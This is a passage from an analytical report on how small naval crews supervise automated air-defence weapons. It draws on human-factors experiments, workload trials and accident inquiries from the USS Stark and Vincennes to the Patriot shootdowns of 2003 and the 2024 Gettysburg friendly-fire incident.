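The formula also assumes that each boat gets attention the moment it needs it. In practice two boats may need help together, and one has to wait. Or the operator may not notice that a boat needs help, which human-factors researchers describe as a loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Cummings and Mitchell added both delays to the interaction time:

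*Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

If each boat waits 15 seconds, the fan-out drops from 5 to 60 ÷ 30 + 1, or 3.

They offered this as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control. Even the limit is rough, because waiting time depends partly on the number of vehicles. An operator who goes from five boats to three will have shorter queues. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, criticizes existing fan-out models as too optimistic. One reason it gives is that neglect time conflates what the robot can do with what the operator does. A boat might manage alone for ten minutes while a nervous operator checks it every two, and it isn't clear which figure the formula should use.

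In combat, neglect time can fall sharply within seconds. An armed vessel on a quiet patrol might need a 15-second check every half hour, which gives a fan-out of 121. When missiles appear and each vessel needs attention every 15 seconds, the fan-out is 2. The crew facing the fast missile in the earlier example had about 12 seconds in total, less time than one such check takes.

### Four drones and a 30-second veto

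Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, nine of them serving officers or members of an officer training programme. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The participants trained for up to two hours and then did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13.

The software came in four versions, and three people used each. One version showed the drones' schedule as a table and another as a coloured timeline. A third also highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once and suggested how to spread the work out. In all three, the operator had to arm and fire the weapons. In the fourth, the software armed and fired them itself, but gave the operator 30 seconds to veto each action.

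Most of the waiting happened because operators did not notice a problem. For an average of 264 seconds, at least one drone needed help while the operator was doing nothing, compared with 35 seconds in which drones waited their turn. Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling. Others let a drone fly into a defended area without trying to turn it away. These lapses made up 63 percent of the delay in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one.

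Including the delays cut the estimated fan-out by 36 percent for the software version with the veto, the smallest cut, and by as much as 67 percent for the others. Automatic firing therefore saved the operators work, but they still lost track of their drones.

In the harder session, users of the version with advice were unaware of problems for longer than people with only a veto. Cummings and Mitchell had expected them to stay more alert, because they were continually "in-the-loop". Instead, they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule with the computer's suggestions, some of which solved one conflict by creating another, and they neglected the drones. This is modest evidence that requiring a person's approval does not necessarily keep that person attentive. The comparison is between two groups of three people, and the differences in awareness across all four versions were not statistically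 significant.

The experiment measured delays. The software fired only when a drone was at its assigned target at the assigned time, so the results show how well people kept up with automation that was working as designed. Cummings and Mitchell did not report how many wrong shots the people with a veto stopped, and the results give no rate for catching the automation's errors.

### Tomahawk controllers and the chat window

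Sailors can also neglect a weapon because something less important distracts them. Cummings, in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, described an experiment with 42 Navy participants and a simulated control station for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that, unlike earlier Tomahawks, can be redirected in flight. The station's design came from earlier work by Cummings and Guerlain on how to divide tasks between the software and the operator.

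The participants watched missiles on a map and assigned them new targets when orders changed. Meanwhile, a simulated superior sent questions through a chat window, such as how many missiles would have hit by a certain time. Cummings measured awareness by the accuracy of the answers and workload by their speed, reasoning that a busy person replies more slowly.

Workload rose when participants had to redirect a missile and when they had more missiles available. Overall performance also got worse. Awareness scores did not change significantly with workload. Cummings suspected the method, because the questions may have distracted some participants from the missiles.

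The instructors had repeatedly told participants that redirecting missiles came first and answering chat came last, but many still answered every message before turning to an urgent retargeting order. Cummings counted participants as "chatty" if they were still replying ten seconds after the order arrived, and the chatty participants had lower overall scores. The correlation was −0.29, so chattiness accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in scores. Cummings had not planned this analysis and called it exploratory.

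This matters for small crews because the remaining operators tend to take on the work of sailors removed from the watch. Under the Zumwalt plan, one operator would have done the work of three and handled the messages all three used to receive. The fan-out formula accounts for the time these messages take, but not for an operator handling them in the wrong order.

### Nine people on old consoles, five on new ones

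The US Navy tested reduced air-defence teams in its multi-modal watch station project. The project aimed to fight a ship with about half the usual air-defence team by giving its members better consoles. The new console had three flat screens and a consistent layout. A fuller version had software that showed which tasks were due and drafted orders and reports for the operator to check.

Osga (2003), in *Human-Centered Shipboard Systems and Operations*, compared eight nine-person teams on ordinary Aegis equipment with eight five-person teams on the new consoles. Six of the small teams had a basic console and two had the fuller version. All sixteen teams worked through the same simulated watch, while role players in another room spoke for other ships and aircraft. The scenario had an easy hour followed by a hard one and included more than 80 aircraft (Brockett, Scott-Nash and Pharmer, *Verifying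 and Validating the Aegis Air Defense Warfare Human Performance Model*).

One of the aircraft gave several minutes of signs that it might be hostile before it attacked. The teams responded very differently:

| What the team did | Nine people, Aegis equipment | Five people, new consoles |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the telling changes in its movement | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Questioned or warned it | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
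| Engaged its missile after the attack | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Most of the larger teams did defend themselves, but only at the last moment. In a real attack, the delay would have used up the time they needed to consider whether the aircraft was a threat.

Osga calculated that statistical tests would need more than 20 teams because the Aegis teams' results varied so much. But the difference in noticing this aircraft is too large to dismiss for that reason. If neither the equipment nor the team mattered, a split as uneven as 1 of 8 against 8 of 8 would occur about once in 700 trials. Still, this was one of the 25 aircraft on which observers scored the teams, and Osga had worked on the consoles.

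A bigger problem is that the trial changed the consoles and the team size together. Nobody tested nine people on the new consoles or five on the old ones. The result is good evidence that poor displays can cause a whole team of trained sailors to miss an attacker, but weak evidence that four of the nine sailors were unnecessary. Nine people on the new consoles might have done better still, or had people to spare when a console failed.

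The people running the project also had a stake in the outcome. Martin, Campbell and Cannon-Bowers wrote in *Measuring the Impact of Advanced Technology on Manning Combat Information Centers* that the Navy's programme defined success as demonstrating that half-size teams could perform the task. They estimated that removing 23 combat sailors from each of 32 ships would directly save $1.3 billion over 35 years.

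The same paper warned that automation might ease a crew's work at the wrong times. Software is best at routine tasks, which burden people least. If designers automate only these tasks, the crew has even less to do in quiet periods and may have more to do in a crisis, when it must also check whether the software is working properly.

The workload figures that Brockett and colleagues reported bear this out in part. They show how the average workload of a team member changed with the new consoles and smaller teams:

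| Who judged the workload | Whole scenario | Easy hour | Hard hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team members, about themselves | −12% | −17% | −7% |
| Team leaders | −2% | −10% | +4% |
| Expert observers | −32% | −36% | −28% |

The new arrangement helped less in the hard hour than in the easy one on all three measures. Team members' ratings of their own workload rose by 23 percent from the easy hour to the hard one, compared with 11 percent on the old equipment. On two of the three measures, the small teams still had a lower workload than the large ones when they were busiest, so the evidence doesn't show that they were overloaded. The expert observers, who gave the most favourable ratings, knew which equipment they were watching, and a year passed between the two rounds of ratings.

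Brockett and colleagues used the trial to check a computer model of an air-defence team. Planners can use such models to decide how many people a ship needs. Even after adjustment, the simulated Aegis team identified 26 percent more aircraft than real teams and warned 30 percent more. The model represented an expert team that made no errors from inexperience or fatigue, and it included little tactical decision-making. A ship staffed according to such a model would be short of people whenever its crew was average or tired.

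### Would they have caught a wrong label?

The watch station trial tested whether teams noticed what an aircraft was doing, but not whether they would notice that the computer had misidentified one, the error behind most of the friendly-fire worries in earlier sections. The new consoles identified aircraft automatically. Operators still had to verify the result mentally, but Brockett and colleagues treated the time this took as negligible and left identification out of their comparison of the new teams with the model.

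A check that takes almost no time is unlikely to involve a second source of information.

A supervisor can miss a wrong label for several reasons, which are easy to confuse because the result is the same. In the case of the friendly jet with the broken transponder, which the software has labelled a missile, one officer might be dealing with three other tracks and never look at it. Another might have watched an almost empty screen for four hours and stopped paying close attention. A third might have time to look at the track but believe the label.

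An overloaded officer needs fewer tasks or a colleague to share them. An officer on a quiet watch already has too little to do, and taking away more tasks could make her attention worse. A colleague or a shorter watch does little for an officer who believes the machine's label, unless it also gives her a reason to doubt that label. A navy that treats every missed error as a workload problem may therefore buy more automation and increase its officers' misplaced trust in the machine.

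Of these, the experiments provide the most evidence about workload. They also provide some about attention, since the drone operators' longest delays came when they were doing nothing. But Cummings and Mitchell point out that awareness can fall under a heavy load, because tasks compete for attention, and under a light one, because of boredom and complacency. A half-hour session with at least seven changes of plan does not reproduce a boring watch, and neither does a two-hour scenario that includes an attack.

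Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking. Silence may be harder to guard against on a console that lists the tasks due, because an operator used to working from the list has less reason to search the screen for something the software has overlooked. The two teams with the fuller consoles missed only one report of a new aircraft between them, which is an excellent result, but the trial did not include cases where the software left a task off the list.

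Training does not remove the bias. In a case study of aviation, Kahn and colleagues found that interface design contributes to it even among highly trained users such as pilots. Pointing out that a weapon's operators are professionals is therefore a poor defence of the weapon.

### Why believing the machine can be reasonable

Deferring to the software can be reasonable. Suppose that during a heavy attack a system labels 1,000 tracks as hostile, but 10 of them are friendly aircraft. A skilled supervisor with some independent evidence objects to 9 of the 10 wrong labels, but also to 99 of the 990 correct ones.

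| | Friendly aircraft | Real attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks labelled hostile | 10 | 990 |
| Supervisor objects | 9 | 99 |
| Supervisor lets the system fire | 1 | 891 |

The supervisor objects 108 times, saving nine friendly aircraft and sparing 99 attackers, so 92 percent of the objections are mistakes. A supervisor who learned this afterwards would probably object less often, and a commander whose ship was under attack might insist that they do.

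Now suppose the same system runs on a day with little enemy activity and heavy friendly traffic, and half of the 1,000 tracks it labels hostile are friendly. The same supervisor objects to 450 friendly aircraft and 50 attackers, so 90 percent of the objections are right, even though the supervisor is no more skilled than before.

A supervisor therefore can't settle once and for all how much to trust the system, because the right amount depends on what is in the sky. The crew may have information about that which the software lacks, such as intelligence reports, flight schedules or the fact that the enemy has hardly any aircraft left. If a crew learns to trust the system during missile attacks, when that trust is appropriate, and trusts it just as much on a day of friendly traffic, it will approve or fail to veto shots that it had good reason to question.

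The example also shows why the number of vetoes is a bad measure of supervision. A crew may never object because the system is nearly always right, or because the crew isn't watching. To tell which, a navy would have to show its crews wrong labels without warning and count how many they caught and how many correct labels they rejected.

### Trained crews and real danger

Officers who run real watches might object that all this evidence comes from simulations. A cadet with two hours' practice has far less experience than a tactical action officer, and no one's life is at risk in a laboratory if a missile gets through.

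The objection about training is strong against the drone experiment but much weaker against the watch station trial, where the nine-person teams came from the fleet and used the equipment they operated in their jobs, some of them aboard ships in port. Seven of those eight teams still missed the attacker's movements. If anything, the five-person teams were the novices, with about six to eight hours of training on the new consoles according to Osga, or two hours according to Brockett and colleagues.

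The effect of danger is harder to judge. Fear of being hit could make a crew more alert or make everyone focus on one threat, and a simulation in port can't show which. But laboratory results are probably too favourable, because participants in a two-hour test know that something is going to happen. A crew may patrol for months without an attack, sleeping as little as the Navy's watch officers reported, and then face one with a few seconds' notice.

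Field experience shows that professionals make the same kinds of mistake when lives are at stake. Cummings cites a 1987 accident in which the crew of a Northwest airliner broke off a checklist when air traffic control called with a new clearance. They forgot to finish it and tried to take off with the flaps set wrongly, and 154 people died. American warships in the Iraq war of 2003 used chat as a main means of communicating with each other, and a military spokesman said that managing it was sometimes a "nightmare". The Patriot shootdowns of the same war also involved trained soldiers in real danger.

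Most of these experiments and cases are at least 20 years old, and automation has improved a great deal since. Hawley anticipated this objection in his 2017 paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank. He accepted that the technology was improving but argued that the old lessons still applied, because many of them concern the work left to people, which is hard to prepare for and hard to do. The invented example above gives his view some support, because as a system makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of its supervisor's objections will be wrong unless the supervisor's judgment also improves.

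Accidents and personal experience show that trained people sometimes miss wrong labels, but not how often crews catch them, a figure also missing from the experiments. When an operator notices a false track and drops it from the screen, usually no one investigates, and there may be no public record of the success.

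## What do the accidents show about supervision in combat?

Accident inquiries are the most detailed public record of supervision in combat. After a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators work out what the screens showed, what each person believed and how many seconds the crew had left to decide.

### USS Stark: a gun that nobody had switched on

In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf with two Exocet anti-ship missiles. According to Military Machine, a website on military equipment, the ship's Phalanx gun worked, but the crew did not activate it before the missiles struck. The first missile failed to explode, but its burning fuel spread through the crew's quarters. The second blew a hole in the hull, and 37 sailors died.

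A Phalanx in automatic mode would not have had to wait for a sailor to recognise the attack. It could still have missed, or had no clear line of fire, so the case doesn't prove that the setting alone caused the 37 deaths.

The same website reports that the Navy then required ships in combat zones to keep Phalanx in automatic mode. Captains also received revised rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that under these rules captains did not have to wait until someone shot at them and had "an unambiguous responsibility to protect their units and people."

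An alarm in February 1988 shows one way to apply both changes. A Silkworm, a large anti-ship missile, seemed to be approaching two American warships, the *Chandler* and the *Reuben James*. The Los Angeles Times' *Probe Urged in Missile Firing Near U.S. Warship* reports that the Phalanx was set to fire by itself if the missile came close, while the longer-range missiles waited for a human order. The officer responsible for that order said he came within about a minute of firing but held back. A superior later said that firing would have been correct and that holding fire was not incorrect either.

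### Iran Air 655: correct data and a wrong belief

Less than five months later, on 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and Crowe reviewed his findings.

A person decided to fire, in very bad conditions. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at close range, one of its guns was out of action, and a full turn at 30 knots made the ship heel sharply. Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, and flew towards the ship.

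Aegis tracked the aircraft correctly as it climbed, but the crew came to believe that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

The identification supervisor labelled the airliner a fighter after seeing a reply in Mode II, a military code that Iranian F-14s were using. The airliner was not sending that code. Crowe thought the reply might have come from another aircraft, because the supervisor had aimed the query at the airfield and its range setting did not automatically follow the airliner. Snopes, a fact-checking website, reports that the consoles showed only Mode III, which civilian aircraft also use, though the crew remembered otherwise. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody else in the combat information centre disputed the F-14 label.

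The mistake about altitude came later, when the aircraft was less than 15 nautical miles away and the tactical information coordinator reported that it was losing height. The aircraft was above 13,000 feet and still climbing when the ship fired. Three other people on watch also believed it was descending, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that belief independently.

Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after he learned of the aircraft, and he decided 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that it was descending. He could have stopped the engagement, and anyone who read the altitude correctly could have given him a reason to. But the large shared display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out during the gun battle, someone had to read the altitude twice, a few seconds apart, and compare the numbers.

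Crowe concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that nobody aboard was culpable. He placed the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner fly into it. He also argued that the crew's mistakes were not decisive, because without the F-14 label the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would still have had to treat it as a threat.

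That argument is stronger for the label than for the altitude. Crowe himself accepted that a climb or descent could be a significant indicator, and Rogers gave the order to fire within half a minute of the false altitude report. But the aircraft was also about to come too close for his missiles to work, and the inquiry could not separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of the report.

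Crowe had a stake in the review because he had announced soon after the shootdown that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty found that it was slower, climbing and inside the corridor. All of Crowe's errors made the airliner look more like an attacker.

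### USS Jarrett: automatic fire at a friendly ship's decoys

The *Vincennes* crew reached the wrong conclusion despite having correct sensor data. Three years later, a Phalanx automatically locked on to the wrong target.

On 25 February 1991, the battleship USS *Missouri* was shelling Iraqi troops on the coast, supported by ships including the frigate USS *Jarrett*. *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, an article on the military news site TWZ, describes two alarms that day. During the first, Iraq fired a real Silkworm missile. The *Missouri*'s crew switched its four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic, but the guns did not fire. The *Jarrett*'s Phalanx did not fire either, because the missile was out of its range.

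In the afternoon the British destroyer HMS *Exeter* reported that another missile was probably on its way. Smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up had caused the alarm. The *Missouri* launched chaff, a decoy cloud of radar-reflecting material, which drifted down between it and the *Jarrett*. The *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, already in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of its rounds hit the *Missouri*.

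The Fandom wiki page *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* places the shooting during the real attack instead, and reports four hits and no injuries. TWZ's sequence is more convincing because it explains how the two alarms were confused, but neither account is an official inquiry. In both, the gun was in automatic mode and fired at a friendly ship's decoys.

The gun fires four rounds in about a twentieth of a second, too quickly for a sailor to see the mistake and stop them. The crew could have intervened earlier by taking the gun out of automatic, since a nearby friendly ship might launch decoys. During a missile alarm, though, few captains would want to switch off their last defence, especially after the attack on the *Stark*.

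### The Tornado: a crew approved a wrong label

Patriot crews also made mistakes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 22 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base, killing both men aboard. The main public source is the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

The battery's main task was to protect troops from ballistic missiles. It could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. As the Tornado began its descent, the battery's screen showed the symbol for such a missile, coming straight at the crew. The system sent an identification query and got no reply. With about one minute to decide, the crew believed the symbol and fired.

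So a person approved this shot, and the approval was worth little, because the crew had almost nothing to check the label against:

- The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
- All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded that code into the battery's equipment.
- The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

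The Board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was about to change. The crew did not know that, and waiting could have killed them if the original classification had been right.

The Board listed eight contributory factors. One was that the software's description of an anti-radiation missile was far too broad, covering types from all over the world when the crew only needed to consider Iraq's weapons. Another was the crew's training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and spent little time on false alarms.

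US Central Command, which ran the war, reached a narrower conclusion. It attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British finding is more useful because it explains how the failure of one device could be enough to kill two people. The British Board also criticised its own side for the aircraft's equipment, the planned routes and the instructions to aircrew about flying without working identification.

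### The Hornet: launchers brought to "ready"

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby to allow a second check before any Patriot fired. This precaution failed near Karbala on 2 April 2003, when two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying his F/A-18 Hornet back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*.

According to Central Command's findings, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook a Navy jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The agreement made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

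According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC News report, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, supports this account. It quotes Central Command as finding that the centre had ordered the battery "to launch status" and had broken procedure in doing so.

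The two accounts differ on what the radars had detected. According to Central Command's summary, the crews mistook the jet for a missile. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a track where there was no missile. The Patriot missile flew to that location, switched on its seeker and found the Hornet, which "was simply in the wrong place at the wrong time."

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the crews misread the jet, a working check for friendly aircraft might have saved it. If the track was a phantom, they needed a way to recognise interference, and reports from more radars could have made matters worse if the same interference affected them all. The four people on the *Vincennes* who believed the aircraft was descending present a similar problem, because agreement between people or radars is good evidence only when their reports are independent.

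After the launch, someone could in theory still have destroyed the missiles in flight. According to Hawley, an Army board thought there was enough evidence to justify doing so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. White's father, relying on what Navy officials had told him, said the missiles destroyed the jet less than ten seconds after his son tried to evade them. In those seconds the director would have had to realise that the battery had fired, discover that the target was not a missile and get an order through. Central Command's spokeswoman later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

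### Why rare errors were enough

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's whole record in the invasion. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas Patriot was defending, and the batteries engaged all nine. The board counted eight definite successes and one probable one. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries. The board estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

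Suppose, for illustration, that there were five million such observations and the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million. The crews' screens would show five false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so more than a third of the missile symbols would be wrong, even though the software had identified friendly aircraft correctly 99.9999 percent of the time.

Two of the 11 engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft, which supports the same conclusion. Two losses in 41,000 flights is a fair measure of the risk to a pilot, but an officer looking at a missile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are false. Nobody has published that figure, which would also have to include the false symbols that crews rejected.

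The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries, ships and radar aircraft did not share a common picture, so a battery could be "very much alone." Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. To address this third shortfall, the board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training.

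Hawley agrees with most of this diagnosis but has less faith in the operator. After anecdotal reports of near misses in the first Gulf War, he wrote an unpublished paper in 1992 warning the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode. The Army instead shortened operators' training and put less experienced people in the crews. A senior warrant officer on the later inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. This is Hawley's own account of his foresight, but a warning written 11 years before the event is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards.

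Hawley doubts that anyone can supervise these systems reliably. An Army general had asked him how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answered that people are very bad at this, and that a badly trained crew leaves a system fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules say. The Pentagon required "positive human control" of such weapons, but he had seen officials treat the requirement as met when there was little more than a person sitting at the console.

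If Hawley is right, giving operators more control will help less than hoped unless they also get more information. The board's other proposals, to repair the identification system and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, depend less on anyone's alertness. The Tornado and the Hornet were both on their way home, and a returning aircraft often descends towards the place that a battery or ship is defending, as a missile does.

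After the 2003 incidents, the Army added oversight of decisions to fire and began teaching operators to question the system's labels. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

### The Red Sea: a late save and a lost jet

From late 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, fired missiles and drones at ships in and around the Red Sea, and American warships shot many of them down. In January 2024 a cruise missile got close to the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it. TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, citing CNN, calls this the first time in the campaign that an American warship had needed the gun.

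The *Gravely* had a working last-defence gun, which the *Stark* lacked. Its success is good evidence that such a gun can save a ship, but only weak evidence about supervision, because a crew that had lost track of the attack could have survived in the same way as one that watched closely, as long as the gun was on.

On 22 December 2024, in the same campaign, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on American jets from the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), the ship launched two Standard Missiles within about a minute. Nobody died, but one missile destroyed a Super Hornet and the other narrowly missed a second. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

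At least one of the jets was descending towards the carrier, so the accident repeated the pattern of 2003 at sea. This mistake is harder to excuse than the shooting down of the Tornado, because the jets came from the cruiser's own strike group, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no contact with the rest of the air defence.

Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* summarises the Navy's 152-page investigation as describing a rapid series of missteps on top of a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a suspected attack on friendly forces, but commanders saw the danger too late for it to help. For almost five minutes, nobody gave an order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire.

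After the first missile launched, only "hold fire" might have saved its target, because that order covers missiles in flight. Any of the three orders, given promptly, could have kept the ship from firing the second.

The Navy's summary, reprinted by Seawaves, cites a lack of opportunities for integrated training. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many causes, some systemic, and connects them with the strain of Red Sea deployments on crews in the combat information centre. These explanations fit the evidence on tired crews and untested teams better than the idea that software got out of control.

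### Would more automation have helped, or less?

The table gives a rough sorting of the six accidents. Several entries are open to argument.

| Accident | More automation | Less automation | Better supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark*, 1987 | Probably: the gun could have fired without an order | No | Yes: someone had to switch the gun on |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Yes in the display, no in the firing | No: a person already decided | Yes: someone had to check the altitude |
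| *Jarrett*, 1991 | No | Yes: there was no missile to shoot at | Yes, but only before the gun fired |
| Tornado, 2003 | No | Doubtful: a person already approved the shot | Yes, with the missing codes and a link to headquarters |
| Hornet, 2003 | No | Perhaps: the director might have approved the shot anyway | Yes: he had to know which mode the battery was in |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, with joint training and working equipment |

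Better supervision would have helped in every accident in the table, but only because a supervisor who knew everything and reacted at once could prevent almost any accident. It is more informative to ask what the supervisors lacked. Those on the *Vincennes* lacked a display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked a set of codes, and the tactical director at Karbala needed a reminder that "ready" meant "fire".

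"More automation" can mean a computer that shows the crew that an aircraft is climbing, which would have helped Flight 655, or a computer that fires at the aircraft, which would not have.

Six accidents in 37 years can't show which arrangement is safest. They involve three kinds of weapon and are on record because something went wrong. Researchers also tend to rely on the same few disasters. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence and autonomous weapons, takes its cases of human operators from Iran Air 655, the Patriot shootdowns and the shooting down of two other airliners in 2014 and 2020. Such cases leave out the mistakes that crews caught and the uneventful watches when an automatic mode did no harm.

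The inquiries have weaknesses. Armed forces mostly investigated themselves, and much of what they found is secret, including the Defense Science Board's full report. Investigators also knew how each accident ended, which makes a missed clue look more obvious than it was at the time.

Even the Patriot record of 2003, which includes successes as well as failures, can't settle the argument, because it doesn't show what would have happened if every battery had waited for a person to approve each shot. Lieutenant White might have reached his carrier, but one of the nine missiles might also have got through.

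## How can a navy design, train and test for control by a small crew?

A navy can test how a crew would perform with a different console or better training, which an accident can't show. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that after the Patriot shootdowns, a team from the Army Research Laboratory recommended developing automation that operators could control effectively and reexamining how much expertise a crew needs.

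### Dividing the work

Engineers often divide a job by asking what people do better and what machines do better. A designer who stops there gives the machine everything it is good at and leaves the person to watch it, which people do badly. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, a paper for the British engineering firm BMT, consider how to avoid this on a highly autonomous warship with a small crew. They adapt a scale from self-driving cars, which differs from Sheridan's ten levels:

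| BMT level | Who is in control |
|---|---|
| 0 | The operator; the machine only informs and alerts |
| 1 | The operator; the machine handles minor parts of the task |
| 2 | The operator; the machine handles significant parts |
| 3 | The machine, while an operator monitors it |
| 4 | The machine alone, but only in some conditions |
| 5 | The machine alone, in all conditions |

Frizell and Weir advise designers to avoid levels 3 and 4. At level 3, the operator has to stay alert for hours and then take over at short notice when the situation becomes too hard for the machine. At level 4, the operator can do something else until the machine reaches its limits. A self-driving car can plan that handover or pull over, but a warship may need its operator to take over just after a missile has hit. The operator would then know little about the situation and might be out of practice.

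Designers can create level 3 by accident when they cut a crew. If they automate two operators' jobs and leave one person to watch both, that person becomes a monitor. Adding a second machine to back up the first can make things worse, because the human then steps in later, when more has already failed.

The paper bases its argument on general research and experience with cars, and it includes no experiment of its own. Its advice is also hard for navies to follow, because Phalanx in automatic mode and Aegis in Auto-Special are both at level 3. If a navy moved them to level 2, a person would have to fire every shot, which is too slow for some attacks. If it moved them to level 5, it would have to accept whatever mistakes the machine makes, and in the United States a weapon without an override would need senior review.

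A captain could instead keep the override but write the firing rule as narrowly as if nobody would ever use the override. The captain would then have to accept that the system will not fire at some real missiles until a person orders it to.

Some distracting work should go to another person instead of a machine. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Ship combat teams must fight highest classification level* proposes that one officer in the combat information centre handle all chat messages so that the others can watch their consoles. This would have helped the Tomahawk controllers who answered messages before redirecting missiles. But it takes one person out of a small watch. The officers proposed for the job also usually have little experience of maritime warfare, so they may not recognise an urgent message.

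### The Intelligent Ship trials

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has tried a more ambitious division of work. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) describes a network that connected a naval command team with software agents, each of which handled one kind of task. Suppliers developed ten agents for this phase. One turned written naval orders into data that the others could use, another managed the engines and power, and another predicted the enemy's next move. Dstl added a tool that judged which tracks were threats and recommended a response. Depending on the mode, the operator could accept or veto the recommendation.

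Dstl's military advisers, all experienced officers, played the commanding officer, two warfare officers, the officer of the watch and the engineer. Their simulated ship scouted ahead of a carrier group during a blockade of the English Channel. In the last of four evaluations, they worked through five runs. The agents operated separately in some runs and passed information directly to each other in others.

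When the agents worked together, the officers felt less rushed, generally talked less and perhaps needed less mental effort. But during the planning and transit episodes their situation awareness seemed to worsen, and they became less inclined to trust automation.

Cooke and Tate call these results only "indicative" because they had few operators, had little time to train them and did not swap their roles. They suggest that lack of practice might explain the loss of awareness in the networked runs, because the officers did those runs first. But elsewhere in the same document, they say the networked runs came second. If so, practice should have improved awareness in those runs, and the loss would be harder to dismiss.

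A possible reason is that people who no longer work out a plan themselves know less about the situation it has to fit. A small crew would be more affected, because it has fewer people who might have noticed something while discussing the plan.

The trials don't show that fewer people could run the ship. Dstl was not trying to cut the crew, the data were simulated and clean, and nobody compared the team with an ordinary operations room. *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, a paper by Tate and Cooke from the end of the project, describes a third phase in which researchers designed an air-defence team around its tasks instead of fitting agents to existing posts. The paper presents that team as a concept and reports no results from testing it.

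### What the display should show

In the early Intelligent Ship trials, the officers kept asking each other aloud whether the system was doing what they had told it to do, because many automated processes gave little confirmation. The lead contractor built a dashboard to show whether it was, but in the final evaluation the servers could not run the dashboard alongside the agents.

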